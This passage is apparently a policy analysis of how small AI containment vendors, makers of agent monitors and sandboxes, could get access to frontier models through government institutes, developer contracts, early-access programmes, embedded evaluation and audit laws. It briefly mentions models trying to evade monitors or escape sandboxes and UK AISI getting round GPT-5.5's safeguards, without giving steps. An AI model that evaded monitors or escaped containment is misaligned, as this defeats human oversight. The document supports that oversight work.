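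Staff may also be wary of outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed it was because they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

British procurement is more transparent than these deals. DSIT had to publish the value of its direct award to Pattern Labs and its reason for skipping a competition, so a competitor could at least see that the contract existed. The selection of US trusted partners has no such disclosure requirement. For the twelve-person firm, a secret government list is about as closed as a developer's private deal, and it adds the risk of political favour.

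### Published criteria and federally funded assessors

The most detailed proposal for changing the US process is *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She also objects that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

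Liu proposes two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.
- NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs.

Federally funded centres are research organisations that universities, non-profits or companies run for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 41, sponsored by 12 agencies, with more than $31 billion in federally supported research in the 2024 fiscal year. Liu suggests four that could assess developers' models, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national-security centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and relevant staff. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they do not depend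 on money from those developers.

The proposal would replace one group of incumbents with another. MITRE runs six centres, and NIST has renewed MITRE's contract to run a cybersecurity centre until 2029, according to Biometric Update's *Mitre to keep operating NIST’s National Cybersecurity Federally Funded R&D Center*. A firm of twelve people has no realistic chance of taking over such work.

An established assessor is less of a problem for a small vendor than an established competitor would be. US procurement rules bar federally funded research and development centres, such as those MITRE runs, from using their privileged access to compete with private companies. MITRE could test the vendor's monitor without wanting to sell its own.

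The proposal does less to prevent political favour. Centres that take no money from developers still depend on their government sponsors, and Liu would let the Defense Department, which blacklisted Anthropic, choose the assessors. MITRE's work on Project Meridian is also a reason for caution. The Pentagon hired MITRE to lead this study of future military technology and named Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, as a co-leader. Three watchdog groups sued over its secrecy. In November a judge called the committee's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The case, which is unresolved, shows that hiring a non-profit centre doesn't by itself make a government project open, though it does not show that MITRE favoured anyone.

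In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation also proposed a new federally funded AI laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department. This would avoid relying on the Pentagon's contractors, but the government would have to build the laboratory first.

Published criteria would help the twelve-person firm sooner. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compares the order with approvals for drugs and vehicles, which rest on published criteria. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their tests classified but publish a screening threshold so that developers know whether the review covers them. NIST could likewise publish the security requirements for partners while keeping the cyber benchmark's questions secret.

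New firms' chances would depend heavily on how the criteria were worded. A requirement of "five years of work with frontier developers" would be clear and public but would exclude almost every new firm, whereas a requirement that a firm "can detect specified violations in a supervised test" would let the monitoring firm compete on its product. The criteria would also need to list containment as an eligible function, because Liu, like the order, focuses on critical infrastructure.

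### Conflict-of-interest rules

The US and Britain already have rules against unfair advantage in government contracts. Long-standing US rules cover a contractor that writes the specification for work it then bids on, judges its own product, or sees competitors' confidential information. Britain's Procurement Act requires officials to keep conflicts of interest under review and to exclude a supplier if they cannot otherwise remove its unfair advantage.

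An institute could extend these rules to ownership and require every firm to disclose any stakes developers hold in it, its large contracts with them, and any job offers they make to its staff. It might bar a firm from testing rival models if a developer holds a large stake in it, but require only disclosure for a small contract. Too strict a limit would exclude nearly every experienced firm, because developers are also these firms' main customers.

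The rules could also apply to the twelve-person firm. If it sold UK AISI a test for comparing monitors, it might have to stay out of the comparison. The firm would be wise to ask about this before accepting its first contract.

Officials need similar rules. An institute can ask a director who used to work for a developer to sell any shares in it and stay out of decisions about that company. This would address the conflict of interest without dismissing the director, and the same rule would apply to former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends separating the functions of an AI oversight body. On that principle, the officials who negotiate access with developers should not also score vendors' products.

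### Blind trials, rotation and reserved places

A blind trial would reduce the influence of reputation most directly. CAISI could run one on public models as follows:

1. Staff record agents doing ordinary work and add a known number of violations.
2. Each vendor supplies its monitor in a standard format, and someone outside the scoring team gives it a code.
3. The scoring team runs every monitor on the same records and counts violations caught and false alarms.
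4. CAISI ranks the products before anyone reveals the vendors' names.

CAISI would need about 200 violations in the trial to distinguish reliably between a monitor that catches 80% of them and one that catches 90%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could often use fewer, because every monitor reads the same records.

Established firms might still win, and sometimes they should. Gray Swan, for instance, can learn from tens of thousands of successful attacks on frontier models. But a twelve-person firm that came second would have evidence to show a developer, which a contest judged on past contracts would not give it. CAISI could also include types of violation in the trial that no vendor had seen, so that the results reflected more than each firm's earlier access.

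Open calls, which UK AISI already uses for some grants, are simpler but less effective. They would let unknown firms apply, but a call that scored experience out of 30 points would still shut out the monitoring firm. A short application followed by a blind trial would keep the initial cost low, and the institute could leave clearances and full contracts until it had chosen its finalists.

Rotating vendors would prevent one group of firms from holding every place for years, but it would also spread secrets more widely. If an institute replaced all five vendors every year, 20 firms would have seen unreleased models after four years. Replacing one a year would limit that number to eight and leave most of the experienced firms in place.

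Governments already reserve some work for small businesses. The US government aims to award them 23% of the value of its main contracts, and British law requires public bodies to consider the barriers that smaller firms face. In some industries, however, the US counts firms with hundreds of employees as small. An institute that wanted to help very small vendors would need a lower limit, perhaps 50 employees, and might have to pay for their security checks and lend them computers.

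Developers could still accept the established firms every time and refuse any newcomer that won a reserved place. To prevent this, any advance consent the institute negotiated would have to cover newcomers too.

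## Do firms have better routes than a government institute?

A developer can turn down any firm that an institute has chosen, so a containment firm might do better to ask the developer directly. Several firms have done this successfully. A firm can also apply to a developer's early-access programme or send staff to work in a developer's offices, and some laws provide for outside audits or evaluations. These routes differ in who decides, what level of access the firm gets, how soon it can start and how easily its access can be revoked.

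### Direct contracts with developers

Pattern Labs, a for-profit security company now called Irregular, is a useful precedent. OpenAI answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices. It said it had given early versions of its o3 model to outside assessors, and named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said that, where possible, it reports such findings in its system cards, which describe how it tested a model. Pattern Labs had already worked for UK AISI, which may have helped it get access, but OpenAI listed it as an independent laboratory.

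Outside testers can now get deeper access than the public interface allows. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding agent for outside tests (METR, 2026). The twelve-person monitoring firm could do most of its work with that package.

METR, however, is not a vendor. It takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. A vendor trying to improve its product would have to show that its test also served this purpose, perhaps by offering to look for violations that OpenAI's monitor had missed.

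Other companies have helped developers, but it is unclear whether they got access to a model. Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science worked with the non-profit SecureBio on long virology tasks for testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an entry in an unofficial guide to Anthropic's 2026 system card. They may have built the tasks using older models and left Anthropic to run the tasks on Mythos Preview, much as UK AISI's suppliers could.

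There is no public timetable for a vendor's first contract, but there is evidence of how quickly a developer can suspend this kind of work. After the test accidents of July 2026, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that it later resumed them with new requirements for outside organisations. A firm uninvolved in the accidents would presumably have had to stop too.

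### Glasswing and Daybreak

Developers also run programmes that give selected organisations early access to a powerful model. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists CrowdStrike, which sells security software, among the launch partners, alongside Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, so being a commercial security vendor does not disqualify a firm.

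In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, bringing the total to around 200 in over 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) quotes the company as saying that each new partner had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes many of the partners as vendors, meaning companies and non-profits that maintain code on which many other organisations depend. That definition does not help the monitoring firm. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

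By that measure, a firm with a few dozen customers would fall far short. It might argue that a flaw in its monitor could expose every agent the monitor watches, but that argument becomes strong only once large companies have installed the product. Even a partner may not be free to do containment research. According to *Project Glasswing*, another entry in the unofficial guide, Anthropic allows partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Searching the monitor's code for flaws would clearly qualify, but studying how the model tries to evade the monitor might not, unless Anthropic agreed to treat it as security research.

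Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would use Daybreak to widen access and loosen those safeguards for participants. A sandbox maker could benefit, because a model that refuses to attack a sandbox is a poor test of it. But OpenAI chooses the participants, and looser safeguards do not by themselves give participants fine-tuning access or reasoning traces.

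Early access can end abruptly, and parties other than the developer can end it. The release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* record that Mythos 5 became unavailable and then returned for "a set of US organizations" after the US government approved. A foreign partner would not have been in that first group, whatever its standing with Anthropic.

A firm that only needs a stronger model can sometimes wait for its public release. Shortly before the June expansion, Anthropic said it planned to release Mythos-class models to all customers. The firm loses its head start by waiting, but it doesn't have to apply for access. Once the model is on sale, the firm can test for as long as it can pay, subject to the developer's ordinary terms and with the public safeguards switched on.

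### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is closer to keeping that promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

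Few evaluators will start with that much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier run narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact some details. Only the top tier, which includes METR, has employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier even though it had already published a pilot review for Anthropic, so the twelve-person firm would be unlikely to start any higher.

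OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, about nine weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in detail. For six weeks from early December, the non-profit's staff can work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and bring some of their own tools. OpenAI approves each person, decides on any request for more access and pays for computing, but does not pay Transluce. The public report may not include anything about internal-only models.

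Transluce itself says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms.

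These objections are serious for a public safety check, but they matter less to a company that wants to improve a product. The monitoring firm could accept a ban on publishing results about an internal model if it could still repair the faults it found. It would care far more about whether it could keep its improved detection rules, and the published terms were not written for vendors.

Two for-profit companies do take part in the embedded programmes. One is Faculty, which Accenture now owns and which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, but Anthropic said at the time that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic may have valued Faculty's years of work for the British government,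 Accenture's size, or both.

The other company, Goodfire, is the closest match to a containment firm. It sells tools for interpretability, the study of the numerical signals inside a model. Its researchers will run Goodfire's platform on OpenAI's training runs to look for unwanted behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It gives a vendor access to a developer's unreleased models using its own software, and no public account mentions an institute helping to arrange this.

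Goodfire had advantages that a twelve-person firm lacks. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI later discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report relaying The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, but OpenAI still gave it access. A small investment from a rival developer evidently need not ruin a vendor's chances, although Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale AI did damage trust in that company.

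Some of the terms now under discussion could make it difficult to sell to several developers. Reuters reports that negotiators have considered having a developer's employees observe the evaluators as they work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cooling-off periods among its protocols. If the monitoring firm had only two engineers who could do this work, six-week visits to five developers, one after another, would occupy both of them for 30 weeks, not counting cooling-off periods. By then, several of the first developer's models would be out of date.

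### Access created by law

A legal right to examine a model would give outsiders access that a developer could not simply refuse. Audit laws do not necessarily create such a right, and legislators rarely write them with vendors in mind.

Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor checks whether a company has followed the law or its own safety rules, and can do much of that from documents, logs and interviews without running a model. An audit of agent monitoring might require running one, because the auditor would have to see whether the alarms worked. The twelve-person firm has relevant skills, but it would again have to choose between auditing a developer and selling to it. Its most realistic role is therefore a small part of a larger auditor's team, at a developer it is willing to give up as a customer.

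California's AB 1405, as lawmakers considered it in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that other California laws require. It would also provide a way to report misconduct. A company that tests AI systems for others could plausibly enrol, even if it also sells software. But enrolling would not give it access to any model. The right to access one would have to come from the law requiring the audit or from the developer's contract with the auditor.

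The European Commission has a much stronger power. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, or to check the developer's compliance with the Act when the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

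Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the evaluation for it. They must have technical expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The independence requirement probably excludes the monitoring firm, because its monitor is likely to count as an AI system if it uses a trained model to judge an agent's actions, which would make the firm a provider. A firm whose sandbox contains no AI might be more likely to qualify, but its sales to developers would still cast doubt on its independence.

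An appointed expert would work on the Commission's question and face the same limits on using the results as a contractor at an institute. The power is most useful to a containment firm indirectly. If an evaluation found that a developer could not detect its agents' violations, the developer would have a strong reason to buy a better monitor.

The EU's code of practice offers firms a softer route. Developers that sign it agree to seek qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but they still choose the evaluators.

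### The routes side by side

The institute's row uses the timelines worked out earlier for a contract with CAISI. The other times come from the cases above.

| Route | Who decides | Access level | How soon | How easily withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The institute and the developer, with the US government able to object | Whatever the developer allows beyond government testing | About eight weeks at best; over a year with a clearance | Easily, by the developer or a government |
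| Direct contract | The developer | Up to reduced safeguards and reasoning traces in METR's case | No public figure for a new vendor | Easily, unless the contract limits it |
| Glasswing or Daybreak | The developer | Use of a restricted model, mainly for cyber defence | When the developer admits new partners | Easily, by the developer or a government order |
| Embedded work | The developer | Inside the developer's systems; model internals for Goodfire | One to three months after the pledges, for organisations with a record | Ends on a fixed date; the developer controls extensions |
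| Audits under state law | Usually the developer, which hires the auditor | What the audit needs, which may not include running the model | From 2028 in Illinois | The duty lasts, but the developer can change auditor |
| European Commission expert | The Commission | From the programming interface to source code | Only when the Commission opens an evaluation | The developer risks a fine if it refuses access |

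The direct routes have produced the deepest access on public record. Every route depends on the developer's consent except the Commission's power, which is the route a vendor is least likely to qualify to use.

### What an institute can add

Developers have a stake in the result when they test a vendor's product. A developer may be reluctant to find that an outside product works better than its own team's monitoring, or that a product it has just bought is no improvement. An institute sells neither models nor monitors, so a hospital choosing a monitor for its AI agents would have more reason to trust a detection rate from UK AISI than one from a developer that had invested in the vendor.

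An institute's public purpose also matters. If it found a general weakness in monitors, it could warn other developers and government agencies, provided its agreements allowed it. Transluce, by contrast, cannot publish what it learns about OpenAI's internal-only models, and Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI. An institute could also use classified information about how foreign intelligence services attack AI companies to choose its tests. Even a developer that had received such information could not lawfully pass it to an uncleared vendor.

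Private evaluators also have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that, while writing their report on the Hugging Face attack, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders again. A twelve-person vendor hoping for a sale would feel that pressure more strongly. An institute could negotiate standard terms for every vendor at once, and a developer would find a government more awkward to ignore than a small company.

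Still, there is little evidence that institutes currently have much bargaining power. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert testing, but could not properly check whether OpenAI's final version had fixed the problem. The Belfer Center looked at 211 adverse findings by institutes and other outside evaluators and could document a policy response to only 40, and binding action in just one case. The Belfer paper concludes that formal rules for access, company responses and follow-up could help, which is an argument for giving institutes more authority before relying on them as brokers.

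The most practical benefit would be a shared trial whose results every developer accepted. If each of five developers needed three weeks to check a monitor's security and test it, the firm would spend 15 weeks on separate trials, and the developers would repeat much of one another's work. A single trial at an institute might take longer, perhaps five weeks, because it would have to satisfy all five developers, but it would still save the firm ten weeks.

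Even this does not require government involvement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave the non-profit access to their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and approved what it could disclose. METR has already brought competitors into a joint exercise, but that exercise assessed the developers' own risks, and no comparable trial of vendors' products appears to exist. METR might also be unwilling to rank commercial monitors, since it depends on the goodwill of developers that build their own.

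### Delay and the second veto

A firm that goes through an institute needs the approval of both the institute and the developer. Suppose a developer accepts 10% of the small vendors that approach it directly, and an institute accepts 25% of those that apply. The institute improves a firm's chances only if the developer then accepts more than 40% of the firms the institute recommends, because 40% of 25% is 10%. A respected institute might reach that rate, but one that has lost staff or influence might not, and a firm would spend months in the process before finding out.

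The delay may be modest for firms that are new to both the institute and the developer. OpenAI took nine weeks to sign agreements with assessors it mostly knew well, compared with eight weeks for an order under an existing government contract. But eight weeks is enough only if the developer agrees in the meantime. If the developer starts its own checks only after the institute has finished, the firm waits for both.

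An institute can also expose a firm to political disputes that a direct contract might avoid. When the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from UK AISI, a US vendor working directly with OpenAI had no obvious reason to stop its work. But a private contract offers only partial protection. The US government had to approve the return of Mythos 5 even though Anthropic ran the access programme. For the most dangerous models, the government already has a veto in practice, which a firm cannot avoid by staying away from CAISI.

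### Which route suits which firm?

A firm that developers already trust should go to them directly. Irregular and Goodfire had something the developers wanted and enough reputation to negotiate access. An institute could later add to such a firm's credibility with other customers, but seeking access through the institute would mostly delay the firm.

A firm that protects model weights should also approach developers directly, however small it is. An institute that uses a model through an interface has no access to the developer's storage or networks, so it can't share that access with the firm. At most, an institute could test the firm's product on its own computers and tell developers how it performed.

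The argument for a broker is much stronger when the firm is a new sandbox maker. Such a firm needs a capable model with reduced safeguards, which institutes often have. It can learn a lot just from whether the agent got out, without access to the developer's logs or live systems. One trial could test several sandboxes against the same agent, and the developers could settle the terms once. Daybreak might serve the same purpose if OpenAI accepted the work as cyber defence.

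The twelve-person monitoring firm falls between these cases. An institute could compare the firm's monitor with others on public models, and then on an unreleased one if the developer agreed. A good result would give developers a reason to answer the firm's emails, which they now lack. The firm would then need its own contract with a developer for reasoning traces, fine-tuning and a trial on live agents, because those require the developer's continuing help. The firm should send its proposal to developers while the institute's trial is under way, so that the two delays overlap.

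Firms that need classified tests have no real alternative to government. A developer can give them access to a model but not to the NSA's benchmark, so an institute or security agency would have to arrange for the model to be tested on it.
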